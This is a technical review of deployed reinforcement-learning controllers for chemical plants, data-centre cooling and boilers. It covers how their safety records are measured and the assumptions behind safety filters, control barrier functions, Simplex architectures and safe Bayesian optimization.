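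Yokogawa trained its controller on a simulator of the distillation process. Such simulators can have substantial errors even after calibration. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The calibrated simulator was off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days, and several of its fitted parameters were at the edge of their permitted ranges. On the real network, the controller ran stably but performed much worse than in simulation.

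### Limits on settings and penalties for heat

Once Google's server-floor controller had its model, it used model predictive control, making a new plan every 30 seconds. It kept the same range and rate limits, but temperature had no such limit. The planner tried to minimize the sum of the squared distances from the temperature and pressure targets and the cost of running the fans and valves. It could therefore choose a plan that overshot the temperature target if that plan saved enough elsewhere. Replanning every 30 seconds corrects many errors, because the controller soon measures the temperature it has caused.

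The controller also used the median reading from each local group of sensors. This limits the influence of a single broken sensor, but also that of a single working sensor next to an overheating rack.

Zhan and colleagues put temperature into the reward too. For each cold-aisle sensor, the reward falls by an amount proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − limit))

where T is the sensor's temperature. If T is in °C, this term is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above. It rises smoothly, with no jump at the limit, so the controller can trade a small violation for a large enough energy saving.

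The team scaled the penalties so that typical fan power and the typical total for cold-aisle temperature count equally. Suppose a room has 20 sensors, all normally reading one degree below the limit, which gives a total temperature penalty of about 6.3. If one sensor's reading rises to one degree above the limit, the total rises by 1.0, or 16%. A 16% cut in fan power would offset that violation. Because fan power rises with the cube of speed, slowing the fans by about 6% would achieve that cut.

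*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) classes penalties among the methods that encourage compliance without guaranteeing it. DeepThermal's training combines violations of load, pressure and temperature limits into one weighted cost and keeps the expected total over time below a threshold. Because the threshold applies to an average, a brief, severe pressure violation could fit within it if the other readings were good. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits met on average from limits met at every time step, and notes that process plants typically need the stricter kind.

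A penalty can still work well in practice. Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and set a stricter limit of 22°C. Their controller stayed within it in six-hour runs at three server loads. Two other learned controllers used little energy but often let the cold aisle get too warm, so the limit was not trivial to meet. Making the temperature penalty five or ten times larger had little effect on energy use. But the team acknowledged that penalties "may not be sufficient to ensure safety under certain special conditions" and proposed methods with firmer constraints as future work.

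In the real data centre, software removed faulty sensor data and averaged the policy's latest output with the four before it. If the policy suddenly raised its fan command from 50% to 80%, the fan would receive 56%, 62%, 68%, 74% and then 80%, with the last command arriving 20 minutes after the first. Averaging weakens a single bad command, but it also slows a correct response to a sudden rise in heat.

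### From advice to direct control

The distillation column at ENEOS's Yokkaichi plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not managed this task, so if operators stop the learned controller, they have to set these two valves by hand again.

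Yokogawa and JSR, then the plant's owner, introduced the controller in stages. They first checked it against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong (Yokogawa, 2022). Such a check shows which valve settings the controller would have chosen, but not how the column would have responded to them. Operators then reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted. This advisory period lasted six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

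In closed-loop mode, fixed rules limit the controller, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. Interlocks block an operation or shut down equipment when set conditions are not met. Operators can stop the controller at any time. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Neither the interlocks nor the stop button depends on the simulator used to train the controller.

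According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators phoned a member of the plant's production team several times during the first closed-loop test to ask if they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The test ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, partly because people chose to leave the controller on when they were uneasy about it.

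DeepThermal has stayed in advisory mode, so operators change the settings themselves. Its screen shows the current and recommended value of each setting and marks the larger differences in red or yellow. Operators can reject a recommendation they recognise as bad, but the system covers 70 to 100 settings, and marking differences from the recommended values encourages operators to follow them. The paper does not report how often operators rejected a recommendation.

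The Chinese data centre went straight to closed-loop control, but only in part of each room. Its operator first let the policy control four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. In the early runs, most units remained under PID control and could have compensated for the learned controller's mistakes. This kind of rollout limits the harm a bad policy can do, but it also makes success with four units weak evidence of how the policy will perform when it controls every unit.

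In the Darmstadt heating network, the old rule-based controller takes over if the storage tank's temperature leaves its permitted range, which is 45°C to 85°C during production. The learned controller resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range, without a manual restart like the one in the Trane trials. The two controllers can therefore keep alternating if the learned one repeatedly drives the temperature out of range.

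In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger industrial deployment, in which several coordinated learning agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Control Global, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, 2025). The three-phase rollout again began with a simulator and relied on the plant's existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Cook (2025) gives the savings as 10–15% of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% of electricity. Detailed evaluation was still in progress when the deployment was announced.

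### What the four records measured

| Deployment | Main bounds | Reported running time | Reported result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google server floor | Range and rate limits on fans and valves | About one day per test | About 9% potential cost saving | Google researchers |
| Chinese server rooms | Temperature penalty, smoothing, staged rollout | Over 2,000 hours | 14–21% energy saving, no violations | Developers and their industrial partner |
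| ENEOS column | Fixed limits, interlocks, operator stop | 35 days, then more than four years in use | 40% less steam, no model-related problems | ENEOS and Yokogawa |
| DeepThermal boilers | Operators decide on each change | Tests of about one to two hours | Efficiency up by 0.31–0.65 percentage points | Developers |

All four results come from organisations that built, sold or used the controllers. Global Data Solutions supported and helped to fund the server-room experiments, and four of its employees are among the paper's authors. Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 Control Global article on ENEOS. These organisations also decided what to count and when to publish, though this does not make the results wrong.

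The savings figures vary in quality. Google compared one day of learned control with a week of PID control, and the PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and server load was low. Lazic and colleagues said a precise figure would need longer experiments. DeepThermal's published gains are the maximum rise above the starting value during each test. Combustion efficiency fluctuates, so the highest reading in an hour will usually be above the first one even if nobody changes anything.

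The savings reported for the Chinese server rooms are reductions in the cooling units' energy use relative to the servers' energy use. The largest, 20% and 21%, come from runs in October and November with every unit under learned control, but the baseline comes from two days in early May. The paper's energy totals imply that those runs lasted about 79 hours altogether. The longest comparison covered four units in one room, with 14 days of learned control followed by 14 days of PID control. Cold-aisle temperatures stayed below the 25°C limit under both controllers, so this measure does not show which was safer.

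ENEOS has by far the longest record. During the 35-day test, the column made no off-spec product. Yokogawa (2023) reported that control stayed stable for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance.

The plant may not have used the same controller throughout. Yokogawa's case study reports that a new version with higher stability began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement stresses that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns or different parts of the software. If the model changed, the first 840-hour test is evidence about an earlier version.

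### What failure-free hours can prove

A clean record puts an upper limit on how often failures happen. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

Setting this to 5% gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be far lower or even zero.

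| Record | Hours | 95% upper bound per hour | One failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese server rooms, all units under learned control | 79 | 0.038 | 26 hours |
| ENEOS, first test | 840 | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| Chinese server rooms, all runs | 2,000 | 0.0015 | 28 days |
| ENEOS, four years | 35,000 | 0.00009 | 16 months |
| Needed to show a rate below 0.00001 | 300,000 | 0.00001 | 11 years |

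The data centre's 2,000 hours without a violation are compatible with about 13 violations a year. The four-year record at ENEOS is compatible with a failure every 16 months, and that figure is generous because it does not subtract shutdowns from the four years. Supporting a rate of 0.00001 per hour would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years at a single plant. That rate is about where the targets in functional safety standards begin.

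Pooling hours from many plants would be quicker, since 34 plants could collect about 300,000 hours in a year. But the total is meaningful only if the plants and their software are similar enough that one plant's record is evidence about another's. If all 34 share a flaw that appears only in extreme heat, none of them would show it in a mild year.

Each bound also applies only to the kind of failure that was counted. The server-room team counted temperatures above a threshold. ENEOS counted off-spec product and manual takeovers in its first test, and "model-related problems" over the longer period. A cold aisle at 25.5°C would break the data centre's limit without necessarily damaging a server. Conversely, a controller could push the column toward a dangerous state until an interlock stopped it, without any off-spec product leaving the plant.

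Selective publication also biases the record. If 20 plants each tested a controller that fails on average once every 35 days, about seven would complete a 35-day test without a failure. If only those seven issued press releases, readers would see seven failure-free tests of a controller that fails about ten times a year.

### Why ordinary days say little about rare ones

The formula treats every hour as a separate test, but quiet hours are much alike. The conditions most likely to expose a bad constraint model or policy, such as an equipment fault on a very hot day, may occur for only a few hours in several years. A controller can run for thousands of hours without encountering them.

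A controller could handle normal operation perfectly but always fail when a pump stops at peak load. If such a stop happens once every five years on average, a four-year record, the length of ENEOS's, would have a 45% chance of showing no failures. For a 2,000-hour record, the chance would be 96%.

It is more informative to count the difficult events that a controller has handled. After k independent successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failing the next one is

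1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The upper bound on the chance of failure is 95% after one success and 26% after ten, and it takes 59 successes to bring it below 5%. If each summer is one test of performance in hot weather, four good summers at Yokkaichi are compatible with a failure in about half of all summers. The true chance may be much lower, but there is only one such test a year.

Engineers can create difficult events instead of waiting for them. In one server-room comparison, the load on a rack dropped sharply and then rose again. The learned controller adjusted its cooling unit, while the PID controller next to it hardly reacted. This result is useful but covers only one kind of disturbance. Planned tests could add blocked airflow, warm supply water and failed sensors, preferably in a test room where a mistake would not harm a working data centre.

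*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a related way of deciding whether to deploy a controller. The operator specifies the stresses that the controller must withstand, then chooses between deploying it, deferring to the fallback controller and rejecting it. Wrongly approving a controller can cause safety violations, whereas holding one back gives up only the difference in performance between it and the fallback. But a list of stresses can be incomplete, just as a list of constraints can. And if the tests use a simulator trained on ordinary logs, the simulator will be least reliable under the specified stresses.

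Engineers at existing plants could also learn more from the hours already logged by counting how often a fixed limit changed a command, an interlock acted or an operator stopped the controller. Fifty such interventions in 35,000 hours would be about one a month, and engineers could examine each one. If there were none, the controller may have stayed well inside its limits, but the safeguards would not have been tested in operation. The published accounts of the ENEOS column do not give these counts, so readers cannot tell how much the controller and the safeguards each contributed to its four years of good operation.

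## Proofs for safety filters and backup controllers

A proof applies to every state and disturbance that fits its assumptions, so unlike a failure-free record, it can cover an event that has never happened, such as a pump failure at peak load. Control engineers have proved such theorems for three safeguards. A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if the plant could still reach safety afterwards. A control barrier function limits how fast the plant may approach a limit. The Simplex architecture switches to a trusted controller while that controller can still recover the plant. In all three, the learned controller may propose any action. The theorems hold only while the plant stays within a stated distance of the model they use.

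### A way back after every action

An action can pass a 15-minute forecast like the one in the Trane trials and still leave the plant in a state from which no later action prevents a violation. To avoid this, the filter in Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches at each step for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must keep every predicted state and command within limits and avoid conditions in which the model is unreliable. It must also end in a terminal safe set, a group of states in which a known, simple controller can keep the plant indefinitely. In a cooling plant, this might be a range of moderate temperatures with a spare chiller running.

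If a valid plan can start with the proposed action, the filter sends that action unchanged. If valid plans exist but all start differently, it sends the closest action that starts one. If it finds no valid plan of full length, it relies on the last one it found. Suppose the filter found a 20-step plan at 2:00 and finds no new one at the next step, 2:05. The remaining 19 steps of the old plan still lead to the terminal set, so a valid 19-step plan exists, and an 18-step plan will exist at the step after that. If the filter keeps finding no full-length plan, the plant reaches the terminal set at most 20 steps after 2:00, and the simple controller takes over.

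The proof is by induction and assumes that the plant behaves as predicted. If a valid plan exists now, one also exists at the next step, a property known as recursive feasibility. A plant that starts with a valid plan therefore never breaks a limit.

Real plants deviate from their models, so the full version of the filter tightens the limits along the plan. Step i has to stay within a fraction 1 − ε_i of each limit, where

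ε_i = ε · (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

Here ε sets the overall amount of tightening, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how well feedback can correct a deviation (lower is better). Five minutes later, step 6 of the old plan becomes step 5 of the new one, where the limit is slightly looser, and the difference leaves room for the error that occurred in between. In the paper's example, with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the tightening grows from zero at the present state to 38% at the end of a 20-step plan.

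According to the theorem, for any such tightening, the filter can tolerate model errors up to some size ê. If the errors never exceed ê and a valid plan exists at the start, the plant stays within every limit at all times with at least a chosen probability. The theorem does not give the value of ê. To find it, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest simulating many plants drawn from the model's range of uncertainty and lowering the permitted error until every simulated run stays within its limits. This procedure cannot reveal a problem if the real plant lies outside that range. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The controller learned to do this in eight attempts without a violation.

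Later filters keep the stored plan but find new ones differently. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) draw many random sequences of actions and accept the proposed action if at least one sequence leads to safety. If the draw misses every safe sequence, the filter overrides the controller needlessly, but the stored plan still protects the system. The proof assumes that the model predicts each next state exactly. Some new designs give up the induction argument. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) reports no collisions in its tests but states that its filter does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

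The version closest to the Trane controller uses an ensemble of neural networks as its model. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, separate the random noise that the networks expect in the plant from the disagreement between the networks. For a single reading, their measure of certainty is

G = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

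A noise variance of 0.04 and a disagreement variance of 0.01 give G = 0.8. The filter may plan only through states and actions for which G is above a threshold. The proof assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever the networks' predictions agree this closely. Networks like the first ones in the Trane trials could break that assumption, because they could all make the same prediction and still ignore the action. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that the simplifications they made to the filter for their experiments break its formal guarantees. They also list slow computation as a limitation.

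### A limit on the speed of approach

A control barrier function h is a number calculated from the plant's state. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter allows h to fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, write the condition for a controller that acts in steps as

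predicted h(next) − c ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where c is the margin for model error and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and no margin, h may lose at most half its value in one step. Of the actions that meet the condition, the filter sends the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. It needs a prediction for only one step, so it usually has far less to compute than a filter that searches for a whole plan.

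If the true h is never more than c below the prediction, the true h(next) is at least (1 − γ) times h(now), so h stays positive if it starts positive. In continuous time the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets this condition keeps the system inside the safe set, a theorem restated in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026).

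Suppose the air in a server room has to stay below 27°C, and let h be the number of degrees below that limit. The room starts at 25°C, so h = 2. The margin is 0.2°C and γ is 0.5. To save energy, the learned controller always lets the room warm up as much as the filter allows. The table shows the true temperature for three sizes of model error.

| Step | Room as predicted | Room 0.2°C warmer than predicted | Room 0.6°C warmer than predicted |
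|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0°C (h = 2.0) | 25.0°C (h = 2.0) | 25.0°C (h = 2.0) |
| 1 | 25.8°C (h = 1.2) | 26.0°C (h = 1.0) | 26.4°C (h = 0.6) |
| 2 | 26.2°C (h = 0.8) | 26.5°C (h = 0.5) | 27.1°C (h = −0.1) |
| 3 | 26.4°C (h = 0.6) | 26.75°C (h = 0.25) | 27.45°C (h = −0.45) |

In the first step, the filter requires a predicted h of at least 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.2. If the error never exceeds 0.2°C, the true h is at least 1.0, and it stays positive at every later step. Suppose instead that fouling in a heat exchanger makes the room 0.6°C warmer than predicted at each step. The true h after the first step is 0.6. The filter then requires a predicted h of at least 0.5, but the true h after the second step is −0.1, which puts the room over its limit. Both commands passed the filter's check, so a log of those checks would show no failures.

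If the same error continues, h settles at (c − error)/γ, which here is −0.8, or 27.8°C. A smaller γ forces a slower approach to the limit, but this does not make up for a margin that is too small. With γ = 0.1, the room crosses the limit on the fourth step instead of the second. It then settles 4°C over the limit, because the condition that slows the approach also requires only a slow return.

Using the distance below 27°C as h works only if the cooling can respond within one step. If a standby chiller takes ten minutes to deliver cold water, the room can meet the condition now and have no adequate action left five minutes later. *SAFTER* (2026) points out that for robots with actuator limits, a conventional barrier condition need not preserve the ability to recover later. A suitable h has to include momentum. For a mobile robot, Trakas and colleagues use an h that includes braking distance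 as well as clearance from obstacles.

Checking a backup manoeuvre directly is another solution, but it takes more computation. For the robot in *SAFTER*, the check tests 20 future moments against 120 sensor directions, or 2,400 conditions for each action.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The architecture combines an unverified advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Only the baseline controller and the decision module need verification. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that the plant stays under proper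 control even if the advanced controller has bugs.

The proof depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) give the example of a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover's stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2a), where a is its maximum deceleration. At 2 m/s with a deceleration of 1 m/s², that is 2 metres, so the decision module must switch to the baseline controller while every obstacle is still more than 2 metres away.

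Before each action, the decision module checks whether the action would take the plant out of the recoverable region within one step. If so, the baseline controller takes over. By definition, the baseline controller keeps the plant inside the region, so the plant stays there whatever the advanced controller proposes. But this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute the region. If worn brakes slow the rover at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 metres to stop, so switching at 2.1 metres is too late.

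In a cooling plant, the recoverable region depends on which chillers are available as well as on temperature. If the learned controller stops a chiller just before the load rises, a two-hour restart delay like the one in the Trane trials keeps the fallback controller from using that chiller. The trials had parts like those of Simplex, but one of the two automatic exits from learned control came only after a reading had passed its limit by a set tolerance, which is too late for the Simplex theorem to apply.

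In the original design, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. Phan and colleagues (2019) added two rules for switching back. The decision module can simulate the next several steps and return control to the learned controller only if no new switch would follow, or it can wait until the plant is well away from the boundary. The choice of rule does not affect safety, because the module still checks before each action. Both rules prevent the rapid switching back and forth that can occur in the Darmstadt heating network, where control returns automatically.

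A plant with several controllers may need several Simplex pairs that switch together. In the rover studied by Phan and colleagues (2017), one baseline controller sends the rover back to a charging station when the battery runs low. It relies on the navigation system to get there within a certain energy budget, which only the navigation system's own baseline controller guarantees. If the first pair switches to its baseline controller but the navigation pair does not, the rover can run out of power. A cooling plant could have a similar failure if a fallback rule for the chillers assumed a water flow that a learned pump controller did not provide.

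### Checking the backup at run time

Proving in advance that a baseline controller is safe can be difficult, especially for a nonlinear plant. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their decision module always stores one sequence of commands that it has already checked. Each step then works as follows:

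1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a sequence that starts with this command and tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against a model. The system must stay within its limits throughout, and also if it repeats the last command forever.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails or the check takes too long, the decision module keeps the old sequence.
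5. The decision module sends the first command of the stored sequence.

The safety theorem assumes only that the initial sequence is safe and that the decision module never accepts an unsafe one, so it holds even if both controllers are wrong. The proof is again by induction, since the decision module replaces a safe sequence only with another safe sequence. In simulations with groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks that caused a collision when they flew the planes directly did not cause one when the decision module was used.

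A decision module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy the theorem, but the advanced controller would never act. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states when the advanced controller keeps full control. The advanced controller's commands must always leave a way to recover, the baseline controller must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe sequence.

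With run-time checking, the safety guarantee depends on an accurate model instead of a proof about the baseline controller. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge this requirement but do not consider it overly burdensome, since traditional control theory also needs an accurate model. That is reasonable for aircraft, whose dynamics engineers know well, but less reassuring for the Trane plants, for which the team had no accurate simulator.

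### What each theorem takes for granted

| Assumption | Predictive safety filter | Control barrier function | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model error | Error stays within the bound behind the tightened limits | True h is never more than c below its prediction | Recoverable region or run-time check allows for every real disturbance |
| Known safe set | Terminal set with a controller that stays in it | An h whose condition some action can always meet | Recoverable region, or a safe stored sequence at the start |
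| Correct measurement | Each plan starts from the true state | h comes from the true state | The switching test uses the true state |
| Enough actuator power | Equipment can follow the plan and correct deviations | Equipment can deliver the required h | Baseline controller can deliver the recovery the proof counts on |
| Timely computation | Plan ready before the next command | Action ready before the next command | Check finishes in time, or the stored sequence takes over |

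A cooling plant controller that acts every five minutes has far longer to find a plan than a controller that flies an aircraft. Controllers on small, shared processors have less computing time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes several baseline controllers for different sampling periods, so that the system can choose between them as computing resources allow.

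The other four assumptions are harder to meet. The old sequence of operations also broke some of the limits in the Trane trials, so a Simplex proof for those limits could not rely on it as the baseline controller, even though plant owners may consider it a natural choice because it has run for years. Engineers could instead prove safety only for a smaller set of more serious limits that the sequence does respect, such as those that protect the chiller from freezing.

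Actuators reach their limits when the plant needs them most. A cooling plant running close to full capacity on a very hot day may be unable to reach a terminal set that is easy to reach in spring. A predictive filter would then find no new plan and would have to rely on the old one, which assumed weather that may since have changed.

A measurement error invalidates the guarantees of all three constructions, because each calculates from the state the sensors report. If a sensor reads low, as the pipe sensor in the Trane trials may have done, the measured temperature can satisfy the condition on h at every step while the real temperature is over the limit. Phan and colleagues (2019) assume that their controllers can see the full state of the system. They note that software can often reconstruct missing readings from earlier ones, but that this process is error-prone.

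The assumptions also cover the whole installation, including parts that no one modelled. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make Simplex the last layer of their proposed approach for physical systems that contain large AI models. They argue that even a formally verified property of a model offers practical assurance only if someone connects it to the requirements of the surrounding system.

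### The designers' warning and their recovery method

The main weakness of the predictive safety filter is that an unexpected disturbance can push the plant to a state from which no valid plan exists. The optimization then has no solution, and the filter returns no action when one is most needed. Wabersich and Zeilinger, who designed the filter, warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that "minor deviations can lead to failure of the filter". Filters that allow for model error have the same problem once the error exceeds their bound.

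A common solution is to soften the limits. The software first calculates the smallest relaxation, or slack, that makes a plan possible, then picks the plan closest to the proposed action within the relaxed limits. This method always produces an action, but it may not bring the plant back within the original limits, because the total slack can stay the same from one step to the next.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) forced the slack to shrink by tightening the limits a little more at each step of the plan and putting a control barrier function on the plan's final state. Suppose the limits tighten by 0.05°C per step and the plan needs 0.3°C of slack at step 4. One cycle later, that state is at step 3, where the limit is 0.05°C looser, so it needs only 0.25°C. The barrier function also shrinks the slack on the final state if the plan cannot yet reach the terminal set. They proved that from any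 state within a certain distance of the safe set, the slack falls towards zero and the plant returns to the set. In simulations, a car that started with its lane position or heading outside the permitted limits steered back within them.

This result assumes that the model is otherwise exact and that no new disturbance occurs during recovery. It applies to a single event, such as a door left open on a hot day. In the fouling example, the 0.6°C error recurs at every step, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery until someone cleans the heat exchanger or corrects the model.

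Softening is also suitable only for limits that the plant can cross for a while without damage. For example, a server room can spend ten minutes at 27.5°C. But if the water in a chiller's evaporator freezes and bursts the tubes, returning to a safe temperature does not repair them, so the chiller still needs its own low-temperature cutout.

### What a wider margin costs

The simplest way to protect the server room against fouling is to raise the margin from 0.2°C to 0.6°C. The filter can then tolerate the error, but it also keeps the room cooler when the heat exchanger is clean. If the model is exact and the controller keeps pushing towards the limit, h settles at c/γ, so the larger margin leaves the room 1.2°C below its limit instead of 0.4°C. The plant pays for that extra 0.8°C of cooling all year.

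A wide margin can also leave no permitted action. If the room starts at 25°C with the new margin, two steps with the full 0.6°C error bring it to 26.5°C, where h = 0.5. The filter now requires a predicted h of at least 0.85, so the room has to cool by 0.35°C in one step. If the fans and chillers can manage only 0.2°C at full power, the filter rejects every action. With the old margin, it would have accepted full cooling or a slight warming.

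Trakas and colleagues measured how much a safety filter slowed a simulated robot crossing a maze. The robot took 42.2 seconds with no filter, 48.7 seconds with a barrier filter and no margin, and 54.4 seconds with the largest margin. The barrier condition failed 24.9% of the time with no margin and never with the largest. Their method starts with the largest margin and lowers it when measured errors support a smaller one, which requires a statistical guarantee for the error bound. In one setting, the margin averaged about half the maximum, the robot took 51.3 seconds and the condition failed 7.4% of the time, which was within the 30% risk per step that the designers had allowed. The method also assumes that the largest margin is always sufficient and always leaves a permitted action. In the server room, a margin of 0.6°C does not always leave one.

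Other recent filters adjust the margin according to how well the plant is following the model. Autenrieb and colleagues apply the barrier function to an idealized reference model, while an adaptive controller makes the real plant follow that model. The margin shrinks as the plant's behavior gets closer to the model's. In a simulated flight around an obstacle, a quadrotor with an ordinary barrier filter and an inaccurate model crashed, and one with this filter did not. But part of the margin comes from fixed bounds on the error in the controller's parameters, and this part remains even when the plant follows the reference model perfectly. The engineer has to know those bounds in advance. The proof also assumes that the plant's unknown properties are constant, which may be a fair approximation for slow fouling of a heat exchanger but not for the sudden change when it is cleaned.

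A filter's guarantee can also weaken gradually. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adds a robustness term with two adjustable parts. One sets the largest disturbance for which the original safe set holds. The other sets how far the guaranteed set expands under larger disturbances, so the engineer still has a bound, but a looser one. The paper suggests starting with small values and raising them until the filter is robust enough or the actuators reach their limits. In a plant with little spare cooling, the actuators may reach their limits first.

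Simplex has a similar trade-off. A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the decision module switch to the baseline controller early and often, so the learned controller can save less. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate the region for current conditions while the system runs, and choose among several baseline controllers. For a chiller plant, this could mean a larger region on a cool night than on a hot afternoon. The gain depends on recognising the conditions correctly.

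Some process-plant designs allow for cases where the filter finds no valid action. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* describes a 2025 filter for continuous antibody production that uses slack variables in such cases and tunes its margin to reduce violations without excessive caution. The paper assumes, without proof, that the process remains stable under the filter.

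*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a way to tell in advance that the permitted actions are running out. For each available action, the software calculates the margin by which the action meets each condition, counting a miss as negative, and keeps the smallest margin. It then picks the action whose smallest margin is largest. If that margin is negative, no action meets all the conditions. For example, if the temperature limit requires a fan speed of at least 70% and the pressure limit allows at most 80%, the best choice is 75% and the margin is 5 percentage points. If the pressure limit falls to 65%, the best choice is 67.5% and the margin is −2.5 points.

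An operator or a fallback controller could take over while the number was still positive. *RAYA* (2026) warns that under tight actuator limits, a safety mechanism may trigger too late for recovery. The 70% figure, however, comes from the plant model. If fouling raises the room's actual requirement to 85%, the software still calculates 5 and reports that a safe action exists.

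## Statistical guarantees for constraint models learned from data

The proofs for safety filters assume a known limit on the plant model's error. A constraint model fitted to data needs such a limit too, but data alone cannot provide one, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of readings, and these functions can differ by any amount at untested settings. Every method therefore adds an assumption. Gaussian-process methods assume that the unknown function is not too complex, ensemble methods assume that disagreement between models indicates error, and conformal prediction assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

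### A guarantee that depends on one number

SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015, searches for the best setting of a system by trying one setting at a time while avoiding unsafe ones. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune controllers and robots. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which gives each setting x a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the guarantee that the method needs. With a probability chosen in advance, such as 99%, the true function f has to satisfy

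|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x)

for every setting and at every step. The algorithm starts from settings known to be safe. It adds a new one only if the pessimistic end of this band, combined with a limit on how steeply f can change, still meets the safety threshold.

β determines which actions the algorithm is allowed to try. If the Gaussian process predicts supply water at 44.0°F with a standard deviation of 0.1°F, the upper bound is 44.2°F with β = 2, which meets a 45°F limit, but 45.2°F with β = 12, which exceeds it.

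When measurements have no noise, β can simply equal an upper bound B on the function's RKHS norm, as Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) explain in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. Noise adds a further term. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that can be built from the Gaussian process's kernel. The kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for how closely the function's values at two settings are related. In a common choice, it is near 1 for neighbouring settings and near 0 for distant ones. For a function made by adding kernel "bumps" of size aᵢ centred at settings xᵢ,

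‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The norm is large when a function takes large values or changes quickly. For example, if two settings are so close together that k = 0.9, the smallest possible norm is 1.03 for a function that equals 1 at both settings and 4.47 for a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other.

SafeOpt's theorem requires that B be known before the first trial and that f not change between trials. A chiller plant does not meet the second requirement, because its response changes as its heat exchangers get dirty.

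### How practical versions lose the guarantee

The older valid formulas for β often gave values so large that the algorithm could not explore. Programmers therefore used a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4, and Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that had used a valid bound. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drawing 10,000 noisy data sets from each. The band failed to contain the function for an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882, so it was reliable for some functions and failed most of the time for others.

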